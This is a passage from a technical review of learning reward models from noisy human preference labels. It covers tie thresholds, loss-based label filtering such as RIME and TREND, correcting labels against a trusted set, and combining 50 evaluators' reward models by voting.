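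The short-sighted teacher gave the first step of a 50-step clip less than 1% of the weight it gave the last. The hard task was Quadruped, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The experiments also included a two-legged walker and two robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and tested two learning algorithms.

Tie labels probably helped on Quadruped by showing which clips were close in quality, since the perfect teacher recorded a full preference whether one clip was slightly better or far better. The perfect teacher's answers contained no errors for tie labels to remove. With noisy human ratings, tie labels can both remove wrong answers and show which clips are close in quality.

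The skipping teacher's success is weaker evidence for discarding close pairs. Lee and colleagues describe it at one point as skipping similar behaviour, but their algorithm skips a pair only when neither clip reaches a minimum reward. The teacher must therefore still choose between two excellent clips with almost equal rewards.

The tie threshold was 10% of the agent's average reward at the time for a clip of that length, so it rose as the agent improved. If an agent earned 100 points in a 1,000-step attempt, two 50-step clips tied when their rewards differed by less than 0.5 points. Once it earned 600, the threshold was 3 points. Pref-GUIDE's threshold stays at 0.1 throughout the session.

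The number of ties was also a poor measure of wasted questions. On Quadruped, asking about the pairs that the reward model was least certain about led to more ties than other ways of choosing pairs, but the robot learned to walk better. Lee and colleagues thought this was likely because the reward model learns more from uncertain pairs.

Researchers still use these simulated errors as a test, though they don't always have a visible effect. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots to suit 12 different users. When the answers included B-Pref's errors, average user satisfaction fell from 0.51 to 0.39 in one setting but rose slightly in three others. Each setting had only three runs, so the small rises may be due to chance.

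### Learning from ties when preferences are rare

Some tasks produce almost nothing but ties early on, because every attempt fails. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, trained the reward model on ties with a separate loss:

L = (r(A) − r(B))²

DeepMind's inter-temporal model uses the same formula for unmarked stretches of a recording. The gradient of this loss grows in proportion to the score difference, whereas the gradient from a 0.5 label never exceeds 0.5 in size.

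They added the loss to four existing methods and tested them on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. A program answered between 200 and 1,000 questions per task, using B-Pref's rule for ties. On eight tasks, the extra loss raised the average reward by 27%. The gains on the other two were so large that the average left them out:

| Task, starting from the existing method PEBBLE | Without the extra loss | With it | Trained on the true reward |
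|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball to a target | 1.25 | 677 | 897 |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 0.17 | 20 | 254 |

In the ball task, fewer than 20 of the 400 answers (under 5%) were preferences rather than ties. The reward model learned from the ties that different ways of missing the target were equally bad. The hopping robot's reward rose more than a hundredfold but reached only 8% of what training on the true reward achieved.

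Liu and colleagues say that existing methods largely neglect ties, so their results are good evidence for using ties but don't show that the squared loss is better than a 0.5 label. A program's ties are also more trustworthy than a person's, because the program compares the true rewards. If people answer "equal" when they can't follow what is happening, training the model more strongly to treat those pairs as equal would do more harm.

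Christiano and colleagues had earlier considered ties informative as long as they aren't too common. The ball task shows that even when most answers are ties, they can help the reward model make better use of the few preferences. But some preferences are essential, since a reward model trained only on ties could fit them all by giving every clip the same score.

### Asking about pairs people can tell apart

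An evaluator who compares clips side by side spends several seconds on each pair, including those that end in "can't tell". Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, tried to choose clearer pairs. Their method works from a fixed set of recordings:

1. The evaluator answers a first batch of questions and can skip pairs that are too similar.
2. A network turns each clip into a point. Training moves clips apart if the evaluator could choose between them, and closer together if not.
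3. The computer favours new pairs whose distance is typical of clear pairs. Among these, it asks about the ones on which several reward models disagree most.
4. The new answers improve both the network and the reward models.

In the main tests, a program supplied the answers and skipped a pair if the rewards differed by less than 50% of the average for a clip of that length. In a second set of tests, the figure was 70%. CLARIFY did better than five other methods on all nine tasks at 50% and on eight of the nine at 70%. One of the other methods, OPRL, chose pairs by disagreement alone. These are the results for three robot-arm tasks at 50%:

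| Task | Clear pairs: CLARIFY, OPRL | Success rate: CLARIFY, OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 76%, 32% | 78%, 57% |
| Use a hammer | 63%, 13% | 27%, 15% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 69%, 26% | 68%, 61% |

In the sweeping task, CLARIFY produced more than twice as many clear questions, but the success rate rose by only seven percentage points. Choosing pairs for clarity alone did worse than the full method, with success rates of 61% on the dial task and 49% on sweeping. Mu and colleagues suspected that those pairs were too similar for the reward model to learn anything new from them. Like the B-Pref result, this suggests that a good question has to be informative as well as easy.

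In one test, people gave 100 answers in each of three runs to train a walking robot. With CLARIFY, they could choose a winner in 63% of pairs, their choices matched the true reward 87% of the time, and the robot's average reward was 421. With OPRL, the figures were 53%, 67% and 266. In another test, people skipped fewer pairs and chose more accurately as the difference in true reward grew, which supports using a threshold.

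SENIOR chooses pairs in which the robot moves noticeably and in different directions. Adding it to two existing methods raised the average success rate on six tasks from 53% to 86% for one and from 54% to 97% for the other. But Ni and colleagues also changed how the robot explores, and they used a program that could judge every pair perfectly to answer the questions. Choosing pairs that are easier for people to judge would not have made the program's answers more accurate, so the improvement must have come from better exploration or more informative pairs.

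Choosing clearer pairs matters less for Pref-GUIDE. The evaluator has already given the ratings, and a tie costs only computing time.

### Setting the threshold for each evaluator

A threshold of 0.1 is a third of the range for someone who keeps the cursor between −0.1 and 0.2, but 5% for someone who uses the whole scale. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, also used 5% of the full scale as the smallest noticeable difference when testing a method for personalising assistive robots. Their figure applies to the robot's physical effects on simulated users, so it doesn't support 5% as a threshold for cursor positions.

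Researchers can measure how repeatable each evaluator's ratings are by showing the same recordings twice. For example, the evaluator rates 20 ten-second recordings as if they were live, then rates them again in a different order, which takes less than seven minutes in total. The first two seconds of each recording are best left out, because the evaluator needs time to settle. At two ratings per second, the other eight seconds contain 99 pairs of clips at most 4.5 seconds apart, or 1,980 pairs across all the recordings.

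For each pair, the computer checks whether the clip with the higher rating on the first viewing also had the higher rating on the second. These are invented results:

| Rating difference on first viewing | Same order on second viewing |
|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 55% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 66% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 79% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 91% |
| Over 0.20 | 96% |

For at least 90% of preferences to be repeatable, the researchers should set this evaluator's threshold at 0.15. The table probably understates how often the first ratings are right, because some reversals come from errors on the second viewing. Comparing pairs from the same few seconds is better than comparing a clip's two ratings directly, since the evaluator's standard may have changed between viewings.

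With fewer recordings, the percentages will be unreliable, so it is safer to estimate the typical error. The estimate is the standard deviation of the changes in each pair's rating difference between viewings, divided by √2 because both viewings contain errors. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.14, the error in one difference is about 0.10. A threshold of 1.6 times this error, or 0.16, would make equally good clips tie about 90% of the time if the errors are normally distributed.

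A repeatable preference can still be wrong. An evaluator who misunderstands the game may make the same wrong choice twice, and a threshold on the difference in ratings won't remove a wrong label if that difference is large.

When the threshold is too low, preferences just above it often reverse on a second viewing. The reward model may also give nearly identical clips very different scores, or fit its training labels well but predict poorly on held-out parts of the session. When the threshold is too high, most pairs are labelled ties even though the agent's behaviour clearly varies, and many of the tied pairs come out in the same order on both viewings. The reward model's scores then differ little between good and bad behaviour.

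A high threshold can also hide gradual progress. Suppose the evaluator raises the cursor by 0.01 at every rating during a 15-second attempt, from 0 to 0.29. Within a window of ten clips, ratings differ by at most 0.09, so a threshold of 0.1 makes every pair a tie, and the labels train the reward model to score the end of the attempt the same as the beginning. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would recover some of these preferences but also admit more errors. If the evaluator's standard is steady, a longer window works better, because the ratings of clips ten seconds apart would differ by 0.2.

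## Finding and removing wrong labels

A tie threshold doesn't help with labels that record a clear but wrong preference, perhaps because the evaluator misread the maze or moved the cursor the wrong way. To find these, researchers usually train a reward model on all the labels and look for the ones that contradict its predictions.

### How often people's labels contradict the reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared two sets of human labels with the reward the task's designers wrote. In both sets, a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs in one set and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues called the labels exceptionally noisy and said they limited how well the agents learned.

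Carelessness alone can't explain labels that contradict the reward 60% of the time. Someone who answers without looking will agree with the reward half the time on average, and someone who knows the answer but sometimes slips will agree more often. Chance could explain the rate if the sets are small. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, used labels from the same collection and reported sets of 100 to 500 pairs. Out of 100 random answers, 60 or more would contradict the reward about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. Out of 500, a rate of 60% would almost never occur.

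If it wasn't chance, people were probably judging by a different standard. The reward adds up points at every step, whereas people also care about how a clip ends, as they did in Knox and colleagues' delivery game. The clip with the higher reward also counts as better however small the difference, so some contradictions may come from pairs that a person would call equal. The 60% therefore measures disagreement with the reward formula, and it is an error rate only if that formula captures what the labellers were trying to judge.

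The agents' scores don't prove that most of the labels were right. Agents trained on these labels scored 70 and 89 (higher is better), which would be surprising if most of the labels were wrong. But the agents learned from fixed recordings, and their training also rewarded them for imitating the recorded actions, so they might have done fairly well even with uninformative labels.

Rajaram and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of about 25% between labellers and estimated error rates of 5% to 38%. If two people each make independent errors at a rate e on questions that have a right answer, they disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of them, so a disagreement rate of 25% corresponds to an error rate of about 15% each.

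### Why a wrong label tends to have a high loss

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) relies on earlier findings that neural networks first learn patterns that hold across many examples and memorise the exceptions later.

Suppose 100 pairs of clips look much alike, and the evaluator labelled 80 of them "A" and 20 "B". At the start, the model gives each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so every label pulls the prediction towards itself with the same strength, 0.5. The 80 A labels outweigh the 20 B labels, so the model soon predicts A for all 100 pairs. It could still fit the 20 exceptions by memorising details of those clips, but this takes longer because each detail helps with only one label.

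In the meantime, labels that contradict the model's predictions have a high loss. If the model gives clip A a 95% chance of being preferred, the label "A" has a loss of −ln 0.95 = 0.05 and the label "B" has a loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.0, nearly 60 times as much. Under the small-loss principle, researchers treat high-loss labels as suspect.

A label with a high loss can still be correct. If the model's scores give A a 95% chance of being preferred over B, then under the Bradley-Terry model an evaluator who agrees with those scores will still prefer B 5% of the time. A correct label about a rare situation can also have a high loss until the model has been trained on more situations like it.

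The method fails altogether when the errors are consistent. If someone shifts the ratings by too little throughout a session, many labels will rank entering a dead end above turning back. The network learns this pattern first, so the method flags the correct labels as suspect. Researchers should therefore correct for lag before they filter.

Pref-GUIDE makes comparisons from live ratings and has no step for finding individual wrong labels. One slip of the cursor can affect many labels, all involving the same clip, so the network can fit them all by memorising that clip. A safer approach is to average the loss over all the comparisons that use a particular rating, ideally with a model that was not trained on that rating. If the average is high, the rating and every comparison made from it are suspect.

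### RIME's two thresholds and warm start

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, sorts the labels each time it updates the reward model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far a label is from the model's prediction. This divergence equals the ordinary loss when the label is a definite preference.

The trust threshold decides which labels the model trains on. Suppose the highest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update was 0.1. The model then gave each of those labels a probability of at least e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. If it would be equally confident about the correct label for a new pair, it must give the wrong label at most 9.5%, which means a loss of at least 2.35. Writing ρ for the highest trusted loss, RIME uses the approximation

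trust threshold = −ln ρ + αρ + βs

where α is a constant of at most 0.5. With ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the first two terms give 2.35. In the last term, s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β shrinks as training goes on. Cheng and colleagues added it because an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and unfamiliar clips can have high losses even when their labels are correct. The filter is therefore lenient at first and becomes stricter later.

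The last term also keeps the threshold from falling too low when the model fits one trusted label badly. In that case, ρ rises to 1 and the other two terms add up to at most 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would reject every label to which the model gives less than a 61% chance.

The flipping threshold is fixed in advance and higher. When a label's loss exceeds it, RIME reverses the label and trains on the result. With a trust threshold of 2.35 and, for illustration, a flipping threshold of 4.6, labels are sorted as follows:

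| Chance the model gives the label | Loss | What RIME does |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | Trains on the label |
| 20% | 1.6 | Trains on the label |
| 5% | 3.0 | Leaves it out of this update |
| 0.5% | 5.3 | Reverses it and trains on the result |

Sorting labels works badly if the reward model starts with random scores, so RIME trains the model before the evaluator answers any questions. During this stage, the agent explores on its own and earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. The reward model learns to predict this exploration reward, so it has already learned something about the task's situations when the first labels arrive. The agent can also keep its estimates of future reward at that point, whereas PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on, discards them.

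Cheng and colleagues tested the warm start on a two-legged and a four-legged walking robot with 30% of the labels wrong. Performance fell when the robots switched from exploring to learning from labels, but the warm start made the fall smaller and the recovery faster. However, the exploration reward does not reflect what the evaluator wants, so a model that starts out scoring novelty highly may treat correct labels that favour familiar behaviour as likely errors.

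In the main experiments, a program reversed correct labels at random, as B-Pref's mistaken teacher does. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME significantly outperformed existing methods across six robot-arm and walking tasks.

### TREND's exchange between three models

A model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own errors. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models that select labels for each other. For each batch, every model ranks the labels by loss and passes on the 60% with the lowest loss. The first model's selection trains the second, the second's trains the third, and the third's trains the first. The models start with different random weights and train on the labels in different orders, so that they don't all make the same errors.

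The experiments used three robot-arm tasks (pressing a button, opening a drawer and using a hammer), with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels reversed at random. The robots also received one to three expert demonstrations, depending on the task, and succeeded more than 80% of the time even with 40% of the labels wrong. PEBBLE and RIME, given the same demonstrations, did much worse on average.

On the button task, with 40% of the labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without the exchange prevented total failure but did not lead to strong performance. The robot kept imitating the demonstration throughout training, so part of the demonstration's benefit came from imitation rather than better labels.

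On the hammer task, Huang and colleagues also checked the selected labels. With 40% wrong at the start, about 80% of those the models trained on were correct. For every 100 labels, this means:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 60 | 40 |
| Selected | 48 | 12 |
| Discarded | 12 | 28 |

The exchange removed 70% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones. When each model instead trained on its own low-loss labels, the robots did worse than with the exchange but better than with no filter.

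Keeping 60% of the labels suits a set in which 60% are correct. If 80% are correct, keeping 60% discards at least a quarter of the correct labels. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping a share equal to the estimated proportion of correct labels, but that proportion is usually unknown with a human evaluator. They found that performance varied little when the share was between 50% and 65%, although it could suffer if the share was too high or too low.

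They also replaced the program with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that can interpret images, and asked it to compare clips. It was wrong about 36% of the time on the drawer task. The robot succeeded in about 20% of attempts when it trained on the raw labels, 40% when it also had a demonstration, and 90% with the full method. On the other two tasks, the model was wrong up to half the time, and none of the methods worked well. If wrong labels are as common as correct ones, a filter has no majority pattern to find.

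### Filtering approval as it arrives

CANDERE-COACH (2024) handles feedback that only approves or disapproves of what the agent did. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) reports that the system filters out unreliable feedback online, before it can change the policy, and is robust to substantial noise.

Wrong reactions are harder to filter out during a session than after it. An online filter has to accept or reject each reaction before later ones are available, and any wrong reaction it accepts affects what the agent does next. Pref-GUIDE's comparisons are easier to filter because the evaluator has already finished, so a model can check early feedback against feedback from the last minutes of the session.

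### SARA's alternative to filtering

SARA, a method by Rajaram and colleagues, avoids judging individual labels. It puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, and ignores which clip was compared with which. Clips from tied pairs go into both sets.

A network turns each clip into a code. At every round of training, SARA randomly splits the preferred clips into two halves and does the same with the rejected clips, and a second network combines the codes in each half into one. Training makes the codes of the two preferred halves more similar to each other and less similar to those of the rejected halves. A mislabelled clip is grouped with different clips each round, most of them correctly labelled, so it has little influence on what the halves have in common.

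After training, SARA computes a single code for the whole preferred set. The agent's reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between this code and the code for its behaviour so far. The similarity is 1 when the codes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Rajaram and colleagues trained simulated robots from fixed recordings with human labels, then reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, the 2023 model that learns how much each moment of a clip counts, and with a version of it that drops up to 30% of the labels with the highest losses. Each cell gives the average score over eight runs with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels reversed:

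| Task and recordings | Preference Transformer | High-loss labels dropped | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, from an agent's training | 74, 50, 59 | 80, 63, 54 | 85, 83, 66 |
| Hopping, partly expert | 90, 68, 53 | 71, 79, 70 | 80, 85, 83 |
| Walking, partly expert | 110, 109, 94 | 110, 110, 90 | 108, 108, 109 |
| Kitchen tasks, mixed | 53, 45, 50 | 53, 42, 46 | 51, 49, 43 |

Across six tasks and four noise levels, SARA scored higher than the filtered model in 18 of 24 cases, by 4.9 points on average. Rajaram and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but their test assumes the 24 cases are independent, although four come from each task. Several scores improve when more labels are wrong, and many have standard deviations of 15 to 30 points, so a difference between two individual scores is weak evidence.

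A robot's score is also an imperfect measure of its reward model's accuracy. With 40% of the labels reversed, Preference Transformer's rewards for the walking task in the table had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward, but the robot trained on them still scored 94. SARA's correlation was 0.51, and its rewards tracked the true reward more closely in all 24 cases, which is better evidence than the scores that SARA tolerates wrong labels. On the mixed kitchen recordings, though, its correlation was close to zero or negative at every noise level.

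Ignoring the pairs would cause problems with Pref-GUIDE's labels, because each clip is compared with neighbours from the same few seconds. A clumsy move early in a session may win because the moves around it were worse, while a good move near the end may lose to a better one. SARA would put the clumsy move in the preferred set and the good one in the rejected set. An average clip would end up in both sets, since it wins some comparisons and loses others. SARA is better suited to clips that people compared across a wide range of behaviour.

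### Errors that depend on what the clips show

The tests of RIME, TREND and SARA reversed labels at random, as if the evaluator were equally likely to err on every pair. People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors concentrated in particular kinds of pair. They used three simulated robots and averaged each result over five runs. These are some of the total rewards RIME reached:

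| Which labels were wrong | Runner, 10% wrong | Runner, 40% wrong | Two-legged walker, 40% wrong | Four-legged walker, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 309 | 120 | 575 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 585 | 270 | 360 | 443 |
| Pairs with very different joint forces | 642 | 114 | 271 | 568 |
| Pairs the reward model scored almost equally | 550 | 2 | 113 | 460 |
| Similar clips with almost equal scores | 562 | 0.04 | 170 | 326 |
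| Labels chosen to evade RIME's filter | 565 | 26 | 217 | 508 |

The most damaging errors for the runner were in pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. With 40% of the labels wrong, these errors reduced the total reward from 309 to 2, or to almost zero when the clips also looked alike. RIME cannot detect these errors by their loss, because correct and wrong labels have similar losses. If the model gives the better clip a 52% chance of being preferred, the correct label has a loss of 0.65 and the wrong one 0.73.

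Errors on similar clips did less harm than random errors, and the two-legged walker did three times as well with them. Li and colleagues explain that similar clips usually have similar true rewards, so ranking them in the wrong order distorts the reward model only slightly.

The same effect appeared when an image-reading model supplied the labels for a task in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest model tested mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly ones with similar images, and the agent's total reward was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same proportion of errors was random. On a harder task with a robot arm and a football, none of the models tested gave labels good enough for the agent to solve it.

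The worst results in the table probably exaggerate what happens with people. The program reversed the label of every pair whose reward-model scores differed by less than a cut-off. A person who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right half the time. Guessing would make 40% of all labels wrong only if 80% of the pairs were too close to tell apart. The researchers also left out the tie label, which Pref-GUIDE would give to some of these pairs.

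At the 10% noise level, concentrated errors led to lower rewards than random ones in 83% of cases. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 642 against 652, with standard deviations of 65 and 84.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter, including PEBBLE. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the settings for the runner, 63% for the two-legged walker and 56% for the four-legged one. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than average on the runner but better than average on the other two robots. Li and colleagues nevertheless present these results as evidence that unfiltered methods often do better. They did not test TREND because its code was not public, so it is unclear whether exchanging labels between models helps with these errors.

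### How a filter can preserve a model's mistakes

A loss-based filter checks labels using a reward model trained on those same labels. Suppose that in the first minutes of Find Treasure, the evaluator mostly compares fast movement with hesitation and prefers fast movement. The reward model learns to reward speed. Later, the evaluator prefers a clip in which the agent stops to look into a side corridor over one in which it rushes past. The model gives that label a 5% probability, which makes the label's loss 3.0. This is above a trust threshold of 2.35, so the filter deletes the label.

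Training on the label would have moved the two scores towards the correct order with a strength of 0.95. Deleting the label leaves the scores unchanged, and the next label of this kind will be deleted too, so the evaluator could repeat the correction 50 times without any effect. Reversing the label would teach the model that rushing past the corridor was right.

The same problem occurs when what the evaluator wants really changes, such as from exploring to heading for a known place, because a model trained mostly on early labels will treat the later ones as errors.

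RIME and TREND both have features that reduce the risk of rejecting correct labels. RIME accepts labels more readily early in training and reconsiders every label at each update, so it can restore one it dropped. TREND uses three models, which may not all reject the same correct labels. But all three learn from the same set of labels, so if the early labels mostly favour speed, all three models will probably learn to favour speed.

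Li and colleagues observed a related problem in SURF, an unfiltered method that trains on additional pairs labelled by its own reward model. SURF often did worst of the four methods, and they suggested that it was amplifying the teacher's errors. Reversing labels carries the same risk, since the new label also comes from the reward model.

### Calibrating with a small trusted set

Researchers can't tell from noisy labels alone how many are wrong. Suppose people approve of a certain kind of behaviour 70% of the time. The behaviour may always be good, with 30% of the labels wrong, or it may be good in 70% of cases, with no wrong labels. Both explanations predict the same labels. To tell which is true, researchers need some labels from a source they trust more.

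With trusted labels, researchers can measure how often the others are wrong and correct for it without deleting any. Sumyk and Kosovan did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An image-reading model looked at the final screen and judged whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers set aside a third of the tasks to measure how often the model missed a success (μ) and how often it reported a false one (ν). They then replaced each judgment r, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with

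corrected judgment = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, a reported success counts as 1.29 and a reported failure as −0.14. For an agent that really succeeded, the average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) = 1. For one that failed, it is 0.1 × 1.29 + 0.9 × (−0.14) = 0. The individual rewards remain noisy but are right on average. Across three operating systems, agents trained on corrected rewards succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often than those trained on the raw judgments.

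This correction assumes the same error rates for every task on an operating system. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimated separate rates for every item. They worked with people's and programs' ratings of answers written by language models, and kept 5% of the clean labels as a trusted set. The method has two stages:

1. A network guesses μ and ν for each answer, and the formula above turns the noisy label into an estimate of the true one. Training adjusts the guesses until the answers and their estimated labels together resemble the trusted set as closely as possible.
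2. The reward model trains on all the answers, using the corrected labels in its loss.

The first stage uses the content of the answers, so it compares a noisy label mainly with trusted labels for similar answers. A model that has learned a false pattern deletes the labels that would correct it, but it can't reject the trusted labels, so they break this cycle.

Pan and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted clean labels it had not seen. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse:

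| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on all labels as given | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Co-teaching (two models exchange low-loss labels) | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Best method without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best earlier method with trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

TREND adapted co-teaching for three reward models, but co-teaching helped only slightly here. The best earlier method that used trusted labels barely beat the best one without them. Using one overall error rate in CleanRM instead of separate rates cut its R² on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10. Several methods had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM.

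The results may not carry over to agents watched live, because the labels judged single answers instead of pairs and Pan and colleagues added the errors artificially. They leave the extension to pairs for later work. The correction also becomes unstable when labels are nearly random. If the error rates μ and ν are both 0.45, the corrected labels are 5.5 and −4.5, so a few errors can dominate the training.

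For a system like Pref-GUIDE, an evaluator could make a trusted set after the session by comparing 60 pairs of clips in replay, with time to pause and look again. At five seconds per pair, this takes five minutes. If 12 of the 60 answers contradict the labels from the live ratings, the error rate is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32%. This estimate is precise enough to choose how many labels to keep, but not to estimate separate rates for different situations. The 60 pairs should be a random sample of those with a clear preference, because including only easy ones would make the estimate too low. Like repeated viewings, a replay won't reveal that an evaluator misunderstands the game.

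### Discarding, flipping or down-weighting

Researchers can discard a suspicious label, reverse it, or give it less weight. Discarding is the simplest choice, and it makes sense when labels are plentiful and similar situations come up often, because other labels can then replace the correct ones that the filter wrongly deletes. Pref-GUIDE makes so many comparisons from each rating that losing some does little harm. Discarding ratings is riskier because there are far fewer of them, and some may be the only evidence about a rare mistake.

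Reversing suspected wrong labels keeps more data than discarding them. In TREND's hammer test, the models discarded 28 wrong labels and 12 correct ones for every 100. Reversing those 40 would have produced 28 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, for a total of 76 correct and 24 wrong, compared with 48 and 12 after discarding. The proportion of correct labels would have fallen only from 80% to 76%, and there would have been two-thirds more labels to learn from.

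These counts make flipping look better than it is, because each of the 12 new errors would reinforce one of the model's mistakes. They would come from pairs on which the evaluator was right and the model was wrong. RIME limits the damage by flipping only labels to which the model assigns an extremely low probability, but early in training the model can assign such a probability to a correct label. Flipping is safer when there is independent evidence of a reversal, for example if an evaluator says afterwards that they mixed up the two ends of the scale for the first minute.

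Down-weighting is the most cautious choice when nobody can tell whether a label is wrong or just unusual. If a suspicious label keeps 20% of its normal weight, a single mistake does a fifth of the harm, but a correction the evaluator repeats can still change the model. In the example of the side corridor, each such label would pull with a strength of 0.19 instead of zero, and five of them would together pull as hard as one label at full weight. However, wrong labels also keep some influence, which adds up when many of them err in the same direction.

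With live ratings, a sensible first step is to give a suspicious rating less weight in all its comparisons. The evaluator can then watch replays of the clips with the highest average losses. If the second judgment contradicts the first, the researchers can replace the rating. If it confirms the first, they should restore the rating's full weight, because the clip may show a situation that the reward model has not yet learned to judge.

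## Combining the judgments of several people

An evaluator who confirms a rating on replay may have made the same mistake twice. Other people's judgments can reveal such a mistake, but each of GUIDE's 50 evaluators trained a separate agent, so no two rated the same clips. Pref-GUIDE Voting, the second half of Ji and Chen's method, uses each person's reward model to judge clips that person never saw.

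### How 50 reward models vote

The method has five steps:

1. Pref-GUIDE Individual trains one reward model on each evaluator's comparisons.
2. The computer takes pairs of clips from the same ten-clip windows as before, and all 50 models score both clips.
3. Each model casts one vote per pair: 1 if the earlier clip scores higher, 0 if the later clip does, and 0.5 if the scores are nearly equal.
4. The average of the 50 votes becomes the pair's label.
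5. A final reward model trains on these labels and guides the agent.

Suppose 30 models rank clip A higher, 10 rank the clips equal and 10 rank clip B higher. The label is (30 + 10 × 0.5)/50 = 0.70, which is called a soft label because it lies between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when A scores ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 above B. A majority vote would give a label of 1, and training would keep widening the gap between the scores.

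| Votes for A | Ties | Votes for B | Averaged label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 35 | 0 | 15 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 26 | 0 | 24 | 0.52 | 1 |

Averaging distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one, but it doesn't show what produced a middling label. A label of 0.70 may mean that 15 models rate B higher, or that none do and most rate the two as equal. The label also measures agreement rather than strength of preference, so it is 1 if all 50 models rate A slightly higher.

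The published algorithm uses the same tie threshold for ratings and model scores, but Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range. With a threshold of 0.1, a model's output counts as a full vote for A once the predicted chance that A is preferred reaches 52.5%. The spread of scores also differs between models. Contradictory comparisons from an evaluator pull the scores in that person's model closer together, so it may produce more ties, which weaken a label without reversing it. A model that has memorised its training labels may have large gaps between its scores and few ties. A threshold based on probability would be easier to interpret. For example, the algorithm could record a tie whenever the predicted chance that A is preferred is between 40% and 60%, which means a score difference below 0.41.

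### Voting against other ways of using the ratings

Voting did better than GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE Individual in all three games, both for the top 15 evaluators and for all 50. In the two maze games, it also outperformed the expert-designed reward, which Ji and Chen treat as roughly the best that a hand-written reward can achieve.

The comparison with a single evaluator is uneven because GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE Individual use ten minutes of ratings per maze agent, while the voting model uses 500 minutes from 50 people. The voting model's better performance shows that more people can produce a better reward model, but it doesn't show that voting is the best use of their time.

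The "top 15" results also need careful interpretation. Ji and Chen set the number of voting models at 50, so these results appear to cover the top 15 evaluators' agents after further training on a reward model that uses everyone's votes. Voting performed about equally well for the top 15 and for all 50, which is unsurprising if both sets of agents learned from everyone's votes. Ji and Chen instead attribute the similarity to the votes diluting the noise from less consistent people. Their discussion mentions a model trained on just the top 15, but their description of the method doesn't include one. Repeating the experiment with votes from the top 15 alone, and from 15 people chosen at random, would show how much the other evaluators contribute.

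In a further test on the top 15 group, averaging the votes led to better agents than taking the majority vote in all three games. In another, Ji and Chen pooled the group's data to train one reward model directly. They report that pooling did worse than voting in the two maze games but better in Bowling, although they also describe voting as consistently better across all three.

Averaging the labels can't by itself explain why voting beats pooling, because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. Apart from the overall weight, training on one label of 0.70 has the same effect as training on 50 separate votes that average 0.70. Voting collects 50 opinions about each pair, 49 of them from models whose evaluators never saw those clips, while the pooled data has only one person's label. Voting also gives every evaluator equal influence, while pooling gives more to people who move the cursor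 a lot and so produce fewer ties. *PrefMoE* (2026), which trains several reward models on mixed feedback, makes the related point that a single model has to average incompatible signals.

Voting therefore depends on how well the models predict ratings for unfamiliar clips. If an evaluator's agent never found the treasure, that person's model has to predict how they would have rated finding it. The Bowling result may reflect this. Each Bowling model was trained on only half as many ratings as a maze model, and the evaluators' ratings looked more consistent in that game, so pooling added data without adding as much conflict.

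Ji and Chen also show four pairs from Find Treasure. The vote favoured exploring over stalling near the start, and in two pairs it favoured moving towards a treasure in view over moving away. The vote was nearly even when both agents were exploring. These judgments are sensible, but four chosen examples don't show how often the vote was wrong.

### What the vote shares show

Ji and Chen counted how much each group of evaluators, sorted by cognitive test score, contributed to the winning side of the votes:

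| Evaluators | Share of all evaluators | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
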